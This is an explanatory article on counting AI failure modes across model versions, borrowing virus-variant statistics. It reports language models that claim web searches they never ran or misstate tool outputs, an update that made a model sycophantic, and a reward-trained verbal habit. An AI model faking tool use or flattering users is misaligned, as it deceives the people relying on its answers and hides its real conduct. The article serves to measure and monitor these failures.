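# Tracking how AI failure modes spread across model versions, from incident reports and sampled logs

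## What a count of AI failures measures

Companies release chatbots, coding agents and other AI systems to millions of people, and some failures show up only in use. People who track these failures want to know how common each one is, how fast it is growing and which versions of the system have it. They rely on incident reports, users' public posts and samples of the conversations that developers store, and most of this evidence comes as counts. A count may go up because the system got worse, because more people used it, or because a larger share of them complained.

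### Terms and a running example

A *failure mode* is a recognisable, recurring way in which an AI system goes wrong. Suppose a user asks an assistant with web access for tonight's train times, and it says it has searched and found a train at 9:40 when it ran no search. If it does this repeatedly with different users, the fake search is a failure mode. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found very similar behaviour in real models. Among runs that 13 language models got wrong in a test of tool use, the share with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

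The *case definition* is the fixed rule that decides whether a conversation shows the failure. For fake searches, it has to include or exclude similar behaviors. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines models that call the tool correctly but get back nothing usable, and may then make up a value. A made-up value misleads the user as much as a fake search does, but a search did take place. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), uses a category broad enough for both, "Lying About Tools", which covers misstated tool outputs as well as invented ones. It has a separate category, "calculator hacking", for a model that uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

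Any of these rules is defensible, but if an analyst switches rules halfway through a series, the count jumps even though the assistant hasn't changed. Williams and colleagues guard against this by keeping the instructions of their *grader*, an AI model that labels conversations according to the case definition, fixed and running the same grader before and after a release.

An *incident* is one event in which a system failed or caused harm, and a *report* is one account of it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mostly on news stories, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that the number of reports per incident is a poor measure of how much notice the incident got. A single prolific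 submitter often files many of an incident's reports, and one such person described stopping when new articles had nothing interesting to add or when time ran out.

Organisations also disagree about what an incident is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions. The OECD, which runs its own incident monitor, requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near harm. If an assistant fakes a search but happens to give the right train time, that falls outside the OECD's definition but could perhaps fit the database's. The paper also lists as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many, so 20,000 faked searches in a month could count as 1 incident or 20,000.

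The denominator is *exposure*, the amount of use in which the failure could have happened. For the fake search, this is the number of requests that call for a search, which is smaller than the total. *Prevalence* is the share of sampled uses that show the failure, often given per 100,000, and it depends heavily on which uses go into the sample. If one request in ten calls for a search, a prevalence of 200 per 100,000 requests is the same as 2,000 per 100,000 search requests.

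*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for settling what a count will measure before counting begins. The analyst fills in the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For the fake search, the result is: among requests to the assistant that call for a web search, in how many per month does it claim a search it did not run?

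### Three factors in one number

Both Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues warn that a raw count of incidents runs three quantities together. As a formula:

expected reports = exposure × failure rate per use × reporting probability

The *reporting probability* is the chance that an actual failure ends up in the data. Here is an invented four-month history of the fake search.

| Month | Requests calling for a search | Fake searches per 100,000 | Fake searches | Share reported | Expected reports |
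|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 million | 200 | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| February | 20 million | 200 | 40,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 40 |
| March | 20 million | 400 | 80,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 80 |
| April | 20 million | 400 | 80,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 160 |

In February the assistant gained users. In March its failure rate doubled, perhaps because of an update. In April a newspaper wrote about fake searches, and more people knew to complain. Someone who has only the last column sees three identical doublings and an eightfold rise, even though the failure rate doubled only once.

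Write E for exposure, f for the failure rate, p for the reporting probability and R for expected reports. Between two periods,

R₂/R₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (f₂/f₁) × (p₂/p₁)

If p stays constant, it cancels, even though nobody knows its value. An analyst who can also estimate the growth in exposure can work out the growth in the failure rate. Mengesha and colleagues therefore trust trends more than absolute numbers, because a stable bias distorts a trend much less.

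Reporting may not be stable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing pressures on it. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, while growing familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy, so fewer get written up. Nobody can predict which pressure will be stronger in a given year.

Exposure moves a lot too. The Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), lists OpenAI's public figures for ChatGPT: 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million that October and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026. If people used it and complained about it at the same rate throughout, complaints about any unchanging flaw should have doubled in those first eight months. (Weekly users are a rough measure of exposure, since each user may also send more messages than before.)

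The formula gives an expected number of reports, and real counts scatter around it. With 20 expected reports and reporters who act independently, a count from about 12 to 29 is unremarkable. Reporters often don't act independently, because one popular post prompts others, so the true scatter is wider. Some reports will also be wrong. For example, a user who sees no link in an answer may accuse the assistant of faking a search that it did run. The formula doesn't account for false reports, so an analyst has to remove them before using it.

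The failure rate and the reporting probability can also change together. If a new version faked searches twice as often but more convincingly, so that users caught half as large a share of them, the number of reports would stay the same.

### Reports and sampled logs

Incident reports count failures without giving the total number of uses, and people choose whether to file them. Richards, Benn and Zilka note that incident data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than occurrence. Reports also tend to miss failures that are gradual or hard to notice. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that slow harms such as growing dependency rarely produce a single event for anyone to report. The fake search has a milder version of the same problem, since a user who gets a plausible train time has little reason to suspect anything.

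*Sampled logs* are conversations or agent sessions drawn from all recorded use, whether or not anyone complained. They provide both the numerator and the denominator of a failure rate. If the developer in the table had checked 100,000 randomly chosen search requests each month, it would have found about 200 fake searches a month in January and February and about 400 a month in March and April, give or take 15 or 20. The new users and the newspaper article would not have affected these counts.

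Williams and colleagues measured failure rates in real traffic. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, "Lying About Tools" rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000 assistant turns (a turn is one reply), and calculator hacking rose from 11.0 to 35.2. More users alone can't explain a threefold rise in a rate, but a change in what people were asking for could explain at least part of it.

People use incident reports mainly because the developer holds the logs, and outsiders have to rely on what it publishes. Even the developer has an incomplete view. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that its privacy controls limit when engineers can look at conversations, especially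 ones that users have not sent in as feedback. These limits slowed its search for the bugs behind a wave of complaints.

Samples also miss rare events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Reports can come from any conversation, and people notice problems that nobody has built a detector for. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which humans reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Reports are therefore useful for discovering that a failure exists, but on their own they are a poor measure of how common it is.

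### Why the version matters

If the overall prevalence of fake searches rises for two months, a single version may be getting worse. Alternatively, users may be moving from an old version with a low rate to a new one with a high rate, while neither version changes (a *mix shift*). The two problems need different fixes, but analysts can't tell them apart without a version label on each case.

The version label in a failure report has to be more specific than the product name. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One update made the model markedly more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began rolling out that update on 24 April and started withdrawing it on 28 April, so a complaint about "GPT-4o" from that week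 could concern either of two quite different models.

A usable version label includes the software build as well as the model, because changes to the software can also affect how an AI performs. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Together, the complaints looked like one broad, patchy decline, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the software around the models. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, and on 16 April it added an instruction to be brief. The March changes affected two Claude models, and the April change affected those two plus a newer one.

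Incident reports often omit the model version. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's template for serious incidents covers software and firmware versions, while the OECD's framework focuses more on how and where people were using the system. For incidents known only from the press, the version information may not exist. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable, including about the systems' technical details.

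### What "spreading" can mean

People say that a failure is spreading in at least three different situations.

The count of a failure may rise because users are adopting a model version that has it. The developer often controls how quickly they switch. OpenAI, for example, rolled out the sycophantic GPT-4o update over two days.

A later version may inherit the failure through training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit of using words like "goblin" to a reward the company used to train one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. OpenAI retired that personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its training data contained many examples of the habit, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor did. Failures inherited this way spread slowly, at the pace of new releases, and continue to spread after the original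 source is removed.

The circumstances of use may also change while the model stays the same. In August 2025 a bug at Anthropic sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, which degraded the answers. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they balanced traffic between servers. In the worst hour two days later, the bug affected 16% of requests.

The rate of fake searches also depends on the software around the model. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, most of the fabrication by commercial models occurred because the model wrote its tool call and final answer together. The test software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with that software and in 93.5% through its native interface. A company could therefore change its rate of fake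 searches without retraining the model. How people use a model matters too. OpenAI remarked in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year before, which gave a flattering model more chances to do harm.

All three kinds of spread affect the failure rate. A growing user base produces more failures in total. This increase matters to the people who deal with the consequences, but it is not evidence that the failure has reached a new version.

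### Four questions for any count

- What is the denominator? For self-driving cars it can be miles driven. For chatbots, outsiders often have nothing better than a company's announcement of weekly users.
- Is the version known, including the software around the model?
- Did the case definition stay fixed? Replacing the grader can break a series as thoroughly as rewriting the rule.
- Did reporting stay constant? Besides publicity, this covers the *reporting delay*, the time between an incident and its appearance in the data. Abraham and colleagues put it at days to months, so the latest months in a database look quieter than they were.

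Few sources do well on all four. Mengesha and colleagues allow for this by having the analyst give no estimate when experts cannot agree, or when their plausible range for the harm or the exposure spans more than a factor of 100.

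## Virus variants: estimating relative growth from sampled counts

In November 2020, scientists in England found a new variant of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. They named it B.1.1.7, and it later became known as Alpha. Health officials needed to know whether it spread faster than the variants around it. They couldn't judge this from case numbers, because the amount of testing kept changing and a national lockdown that month was pushing total infections down. But laboratories were also reading the genomes of a sample of positive tests, which showed which variant each person had. Much like someone who tracks AI failures, the researchers had a sample that was sorted into types and changed in size from week to week.

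### The slope of the log-odds

Suppose two types each grow exponentially. At time t their numbers are

N₁ = C₁e^(r₁t) and N₂ = C₂e^(r₂t)

where C is the starting number and r the growth rate. Let s be the share of the total that belongs to type 1. The odds of type 1 are s/(1−s), which equals N₁/N₂. Taking the natural logarithm gives

ln(s/(1−s)) = a + (r₁ − r₂)t, with a = ln(C₁/C₂)

So the log-odds follow a straight line whose slope is the difference between the two growth rates. The total volume of sampling doesn't affect the odds, because if a laboratory sequences twice as many genomes one week, both counts double.

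The *doubling time* of the odds is ln 2 divided by the slope. While a type is rare, its share doubles at nearly the same pace. As the type becomes common, its share levels off towards 100%, but the odds keep doubling.

Analysts usually fit the line by logistic regression. *Relative Contagiousness of Emerging Virus Variants* (2021) treats the number of new-variant cases in each period as a binomial draw, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, and finds the values of a and the slope that make the observed counts most likely. The method works only if each period's sample is representative.

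The same calculation works for AI failures. Suppose an analyst samples 400 failures of an assistant in week 0 and finds that 20 are fake searches. Four weeks later, a sample of 600 failures includes 90 fake searches.

| | Week 0 | Week 4 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake searches | 20 | 90 | 4.5-fold |
| All sampled failures | 400 | 600 | 1.5-fold |
| Share | 5% | 15% | 3-fold |
| Odds | 20/380 = 0.053 | 90/510 = 0.176 | 3.35-fold |

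The raw count exaggerates the growth because the second sample is larger. The slope is ln(3.35)/4, or 0.30 a week, so the odds double in about 2.3 weeks.

With only two samples, the standard error of the change in log-odds is √(1/20 + 1/380 + 1/90 + 1/510) = 0.256. Dividing by four weeks gives 0.064, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 0.18 to 0.43 a week, which corresponds to doubling times of 1.6 to 3.9 weeks. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 early cases, so even an unlimited sample in week 4 would only narrow the interval to about 0.19 to 0.41.

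The slope measures growth relative to the other failures in the sample. A slope of 0.30 could mean that fake searches are growing by 35% a week while other failures hold steady. It could equally mean that fake searches are holding steady while other failures fall by 26% a week, perhaps because the developer is fixing other bugs. An analyst with sampled logs can avoid this ambiguity by comparing uses that show a fake search with all those that don't. The slope then measures growth in the failure rate per use.

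Exposure cancels out only if both types of failure can occur in the same uses. If people start asking for more web searches, fake searches will become more common relative to arithmetic mistakes, even though the assistant is no worse at either task.

### Alpha in England

Volz, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England*, compared 1,904 Alpha genomes with 48,128 others that laboratories had collected between October and 5 December 2020. They fitted the log-odds line in three regions and found that Alpha's advantage was 49% to 53% per generation. (A generation is the time from one infection to the infections it causes, which they took to be 6.5 days.)

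Their second, much larger source of data was ordinary test results. Alpha has a mutation that made a common laboratory test miss one of its target genes, the S gene, while still coming back positive. From mid-November, more than 97% of the tests with this pattern were Alpha, so a test result could identify Alpha without genome sequencing. Alpha's growth in these tests closely matched its growth in the genomes.

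The researchers then used the test results to compare Alpha cases with other cases in 42 areas of England over four weeks, which gave 168 comparisons. In 97 of them Alpha cases rose while other cases fell, and the reverse happened only once. This ruled out a shorter generation time as the only difference, because Alpha cases would then have risen faster than other cases where those were rising and fallen faster where those were falling.

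In *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England*, Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021) used more than 150,000 genomes from across the UK to estimate a slope of 0.104 a day (95% interval 0.100 to 0.108) relative to the previously dominant variant. At that slope, the odds doubled every 6.7 days. They also found slopes of 0.080 in Denmark, 0.084 in the United States and 0.101 in Switzerland.

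Converting a slope into transmissibility requires assuming a generation time. Davies and colleagues multiplied the slope by the generation time and took the exponential. With a generation time of 5.5 days, Alpha's reproduction number (the average number of people each case infects) is 77% higher than the competing variant's. With 3.6 days, which they also tried, the same slope gives about 45%. Their estimates across all methods ranged from 43% to 90%, and the published version of *Assessing transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England* gives 50% to 100%. The size of Alpha's transmissibility advantage was much less certain than the fact that it was gaining ground.

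A variant can also gain ground by luck if it starts in a place where people mix more. Davies and colleagues checked phone mobility data and surveys of social contacts, and found no substantial difference between areas with a lot of Alpha and areas with little. Lyngse, Mølbak and colleagues (2021), in *Increased transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7*, tested this more directly in Danish households. They found an attack rate (the share of household members who caught the virus from the first case) of 38% with Alpha and 27% with other variants. This rate is per exposure and doesn't depend on a growth curve. The AI counterpart is a failure rate per use from sampled logs.

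The slope also depends on the conditions under which it was measured. *Changes in symptomatology, reinfection, and transmissibility associated with the SARS-CoV-2 variant B.1.1.7* estimated a 35% advantage for Alpha, which suggested that it would be hard to contain with lockdowns. But during the January 2021 lockdown, the reproduction number was around 0.8 in three regions where Alpha probably caused at least 80% of infections, within the range of 0.7 to 0.9 seen in the first lockdown, before Alpha existed. One possible explanation in the paper is that an advantage measured outside lockdown may not hold during one.

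### When some types are easier to detect

If Alpha caused more symptoms, people who had it would have been more likely to get tested, and it would have looked more common than it was. Davies and colleagues gave a short proof that this could not create growth. Let p₁ and p₂ be the reporting probabilities of the two types. The observed odds are the true odds multiplied by p₁/p₂, so

observed log-odds = ln(p₁/p₂) + a + (r₁ − r₂)t

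A constant difference in reporting moves the line up or down and leaves its slope alone.

The level of the line matters for estimating how common a type is. In *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance*, Wohl, Lee and colleagues (2023) give an example of a variant that leaves 25% of infected people without symptoms, compared with 40% for other variants. If 30% of people with symptoms and 5% of people without them get tested, and the variant causes 10% of infections, it will make up 11.7% of positive tests. Sequencing every positive test would not remove this bias, because the positive tests already overrepresent the variant. If the ratio of the other variants' detection probability to this variant's is known, multiplying the variant's observed odds by that ratio, here 0.84, corrects the bias.

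If the difference in reporting changes over time, it biases the slope by exactly the rate at which ln(p₁/p₂) changes. Suppose that during the four weeks of the worked example, press coverage makes users twice as likely to report fake searches but no more likely to report other failures. That adds ln(2)/4 = 0.17 to the slope, so the true figure is 0.13 a week instead of 0.30. If users become 3.35 times as likely to report them, fake searches have not grown at all. The counts would be the same in all these cases. Wohl and colleagues warn that detection shifted during the pandemic, for example when home testing arrived. Public posts about AI, such as complaints on X about deceptive agents, seem at least as prone to such shifts.

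Even a constant rate of false positives distorts the slope. Before mid-November 2020, a missing S gene often meant another variant with a similar mutation, so Volz and colleagues estimated what proportion of these results were really Alpha in each area and week. Suppose that 2.5% of all the failures in the worked example are other failures that the grader has mislabelled as fake searches. That is 10 of the 20 fake searches counted in week 0 and 15 of the 90 in week 4. Removing them raises the slope to 0.43 a week, because they made up a larger share of the early count.

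Delays can distort the slope too. Valaška and Boďová (2026), in *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition*, show that if both growth rates are constant, a longer delay for one type only moves the intercept. If the growth rates change, the observed slope at time t becomes r₁(t − d₁) − r₂(t − d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the delays, so it compares the two types at different times. In their basic simulated epidemics, where growth slowed as people became immune, the error in the fitted slope ranged from −47% to +61%. One slope was 31% too high even though the points lay almost perfectly on a straight line (R² = 0.9999), so a good fit doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. AI failures have unequal delays as well, since a user may notice a rude answer at once and a corrupted file only weeks later.

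The newest data are the least reliable. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) describes a project to which several teams submit weekly estimates of variant shares. The data available on 19 February 2025 for the country outside California showed variant 25A rising from under 25% to 50% in a week. Once the late results had come in, the data showed a gradual rise instead. Two of the project's models left out the last 30 days of reports to limit this problem.

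### More than two types

With several types, the analyst picks one as a reference and fits a line for each of the others:

ln(sᵢ/s_ref) = aᵢ + bᵢt, where bᵢ = rᵢ − r_ref

The shares have to add up to 1, so

sᵢ = exp(aᵢ + bᵢt) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ + bⱼt)

with a and b equal to zero for the reference type. This is *multinomial logistic regression*. The choice of reference changes every b, but the difference between any two of them stays the same. If fake searches have a slope of 0.3 a week and made-up values a slope of 0.1, both relative to all other failures, then fake searches are gaining on made-up values at 0.2 a week.

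A type's share rises only while its slope is above the average slope of all the types, weighted by their shares, so a type with a positive slope can still lose share. Made-up values would gain share at first, then lose it once fake searches had become common. In American virus data, variant 24F similarly displaced 24E in the autumn of 2024, then lost out to 25A, which was dominant by March 2025.

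Grouping types together can make a slope change over time, because the group's growth rate changes as its faster-growing members come to dominate it. *The Variations of SIkJalpha Model for COVID-19 Forecasting and Scenario Projections* (2022) warns of this when more than two variants with very different transmission rates are put into two groups. The growth rates of individual types can also change, and *Frequency dynamics predict viral fitness, antigenic relationships and epidemic growth* allows for this by replacing bᵢt with a running total of the growth differences up to time t.

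The list of variants may change. In April 2025, scientists split a new variant, 25B, from 24D, so the viruses they had classified as 24D became a mixture of the two. When the American project scores an old estimate, it classifies late-arriving genomes by the rules in force on the day of the estimate. An AI company has the same problem when it splits a failure category in two, and can solve it by regrading the old samples under the new rule.

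Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024), in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, tested how well these models predicted variant frequencies in eight countries in 2022, using only the data available on each forecast date. Thirty days ahead, multinomial logistic regression had a median error of 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the country. The mean error was 5.8 to 12.0 points, because a minority of forecasts missed badly. A naive forecast that carried forward the latest week's average had mean errors of 13.1 to 38.6 points. The estimated growth advantage of a new variant often changed sharply in its first one to three weeks, which is when people most want a forecast, as they would for a new AI failure.

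More complicated models don't always do better. MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions*, tested 12 models that share information between American states, on data from August 2022 to August 2024. These models beat a baseline overall, but the simpler ones did better in states with little data. The *Collaborative estimation* paper reports that in live use from October 2024 to June 2025, most submitted models did no better than a baseline that gave every state the same estimate. This may be partly because the output of American laboratories had fallen from about 2,900 genomes a day in 2022 to about 265 in 2024. An analyst with only a few dozen failures would probably do well to fit one slope for all users before trying one for each group.

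The sample sizes that work for viruses are too small for most AI failures. Abousamra and colleagues found that 1,000 genomes a week were enough for short-term forecasts, and 200 were nearly enough. But the variants that matter soon make up a large part of the sample, and most AI failures never do. The standard formula that Wohl and colleagues use gives a sample size of 554 genomes for estimating a 10% share to within a quarter of its value. The same relative precision would take about 30,000 turns for a failure as rare as "Lying About Tools" in GPT-5.4, which occurs in about 0.2% of turns.

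### Clustered counts

The interval of 0.18 to 0.43 in the worked example assumes that the sampled failures are independent, but AI failures, like infections, come in clusters. *Introduction and transmission of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7, Alpha variant, in Denmark* traced 37% of the country's Alpha cases to the variant's first introduction in November 2020. Similarly, one customer's AI agent can repeat the same mistake all night.

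Suppose the failures in the example arrive in groups of four, and all four are of the same type. The 400 failures then provide as much information as 100 independent ones, and the 600 as much as 150. The standard error doubles, and the interval widens to between 0.05 and 0.55 a week, so the doubling time could be anywhere from nine days to more than three months.

A single large cluster can also shift the estimate itself. If 30 of the 90 fake searches in week 4 came from one malfunctioning agent, removing them lowers the slope from 0.30 to 0.20.

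The simplest remedy is to count each user or account once. Another is to estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole clusters, as Volz and colleagues did with areas of England in part of their analysis. A third is to use a model that allows for *overdispersion*, meaning more scatter than independent draws would produce. The Dirichlet-multinomial model, for instance, lets the underlying shares vary at random around the fitted line.

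Clustering is most misleading in large samples, because the standard formula then gives very narrow intervals. Abousamra and colleagues found that their models' 95% intervals contained the later data less often in the countries that sequenced the most, such as the United States and the UK. They suspected overdispersion, meaning that the counts varied more than the models assumed.

### Why a version's rise is not like a variant's

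Alpha's slope gave information about the virus because each infection causes the next, so a variant that infects more people per case takes over. AI versions don't spread this way, because a company decides how much traffic each version gets and one conversation with a version doesn't cause another.

The log-odds line will still fit a version's share of traffic if the company raises that share smoothly. If a company moves version B from 10% to 80% of traffic in one week, the slope is 0.51 a day, about twice the 0.237 a day that Valaška and Boďová measured in the UK when the Omicron variant replaced Delta. Version B's slope reflects only the rollout schedule, whereas biologists would take such a slope in a virus as a sign of superior "fitness". The company can also reverse the rollout within days, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Where users choose their own version, a version's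 growth may partly reflect what they like, but it still doesn't measure how often the version fails.

The slope of a failure *within* one version is more informative. If users' requests haven't changed, a rise in the rate per use means something in the system has changed. But we have no reason to expect the rise to follow a straight line. A bad software update can triple a failure rate overnight, and a line fitted through the jump has a slope of 0.27 a week if the data cover four weeks and 0.14 if they cover eight. Neither slope predicts the following week's rate. It makes more sense to plot the rate and look for a step on the day of a release.

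### Splitting a mix shift from a real change

Suppose version A fails in 1 of every 1,000 uses and version B in 3, and B's share of traffic rises from 10% to 80%. The overall failure rate per 1,000 uses more than doubles, from 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6, although neither version has changed. Gaps this large between versions occur, as with "Lying About Tools" in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

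The failure rate can never go above 3 failures per 1,000 uses, which it reaches when everyone is using B. But if the move to B takes four weeks, an analyst who ignores versions will find a slope of 0.19 a week. Extending that line for another 20 weeks, the analyst would predict more than 100 failures per 1,000 uses.

With traffic shares and failure rates for each version, the analyst can split any change in the overall rate into two parts. Write w for a version's share of traffic and f for its failure rate, as before. Then, adding up over all versions,

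- mix shift = Σ (change in w) × (average of the old and new f)
- within-version change = Σ (average of the old and new w) × (change in f)

The two parts always add up to the total change. In the example, the mix shift is −0.7 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 1.4, which is the whole increase. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in populations with different age structures.

Now suppose that B also gets worse during the rollout.

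| | A's rate per 1,000 | B's rate per 1,000 | B's traffic share | Overall rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| After, versions unchanged | 1 | 3 | 80% | 2.6 |
| After, B worse | 1 | 4 | 80% | 3.4 |

In the last row, the overall rate has risen by 2.2. Of that rise, the mix shift accounts for −0.7 × 1 + 0.7 × 3.5 = 1.75, and the within-version change accounts for 0.45 × 1 = 0.45.

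Averaging the old and new values is a convention. If the analyst uses the old failure rates for the mix shift and the new traffic shares for the within-version change, the mix shift is 1.4 and the within-version change is 0.8. The reverse choice gives 2.1 and 0.1. The 0.7 difference exists only because B got worse and gained users at the same time, and no formula can determine which of the two effects it belongs to. A company should choose one convention and keep using it.

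A shift in the traffic mix can also lower the overall rate even though both versions have got worse. If A's rate rises from 1 to 1.2 and B's from 3 to 3.5 while B's share of traffic falls from 80% to 10%, the overall rate drops from 2.6 to 1.43.

The same arithmetic applies to different types of use. If people give the newest version their hardest tasks, its failure rate will look higher than it would on ordinary requests. The analyst must then split the traffic by task as well as by version, which makes the counts in each cell smaller.

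Outsiders who collect incident reports usually don't know the traffic shares, and they can't use a version's growth in their reports as a substitute. Among the failures in the first example, B's share goes from 25% to 92%. The odds that a failure came from B are always 3 times B's odds in the traffic, because B's failure rate is 3 times as high. The log-odds therefore have the same slope among failures as in the traffic, and the difference in failure rates only adds ln 3 to the intercept. Any constant difference in reporting also changes only the intercept. So even an outsider who learned the traffic shares could not tell a version that fails three times as often from one whose failures are three times as likely to be reported.

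## The word "goblin" in ChatGPT, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins in answers that had nothing to do with them. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists some of the phrases that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins". The habit was harmless, and it is about as easy to count as a failure mode can be. A word search finds every mention, OpenAI has the logs, and it knows which version wrote each reply. (A fake search has no telltale word, so counting those takes a grader.)

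### Four versions in six months

The first clear sign that ChatGPT was using "goblin" more often came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few replies asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither word's frequency seemed alarming at the time.

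A much larger rise came with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time OpenAI split the mentions by personality, an optional setting that changes ChatGPT's tone. A chart from OpenAI compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2:

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5, released in April, never had that personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

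### One personality, two thirds of the mentions

Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all "goblin" mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the average:

- Nerdy: 66.7/2.5 = 26.7
- everything else: 33.3/97.5 = 0.342

The rate in Nerdy replies was about 78 times the rate elsewhere. OpenAI took this concentration as evidence that the model wasn't just following a broad internet trend, which should have affected all the personalities more evenly.

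The concentration could partly reflect the users, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games, where goblins are common. But their interests are unlikely to have changed enough between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to explain a 40-fold rise.

Combining the two sets of figures gives a rough idea of how the concentration arose. Assume that the 66.7% describes GPT-5.4, that Nerdy's share of responses stayed at 2.5%, and that mentions in all other replies grew by 64%, as they did under Default. Setting the rate in other GPT-5.2 replies to 1 gives:

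| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in Nerdy replies | 3.2 | 128 |
| Rate in other replies | 1 | 1.64 |
| Overall rate | 1.06 | 4.8 |
| Nerdy's share of mentions | 8% | 67% |

On these assumptions, the overall rate rose about 4.5-fold, and the Nerdy personality accounts for 83% of the rise. Before GPT-5.4, splitting the mentions by personality would have shown only a mild excess in a small group.

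Retiring the Nerdy personality should have reduced the rate of "goblin" to about a third (34%) of its previous level, assuming its users switched to personalities whose rate matched the average of the rest. The fall would probably have been smaller if they had all switched to Quirky. OpenAI's chart of weekly prevalence shows a steep fall after mid-March, but the written account doesn't include a figure for it. The account also describes the fall only in GPT-5.4 Thinking, while the 66.7% figure covers all of ChatGPT. The chart therefore supports the prediction that the rate would fall, but doesn't show whether it fell by two thirds. Even a two-thirds fall would have left the GPT-5.4 rate at about 1.5 times the GPT-5.2 rate, because the rate had also risen in replies that didn't use Nerdy.

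### How the habit got into GPT-5.5

OpenAI traces the habit to *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which the model writes several answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with either word higher.

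This is fairly good evidence. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that creature words were more common in easier tasks. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 21 is the smallest number that can produce 76.2% (16 of 21). If there were 21 independent datasets and the reward was equally likely to favor answers with or without creature words, a percentage that high or higher would occur about 1% of the time.

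The comparison can't show that the word itself earned the higher score. The reward was for playfulness, and playful answers probably contain more goblins. This matters for the repair, because a model that loses one playful word can pick up another. OpenAI did find a whole family of them in GPT-5.5's training data, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

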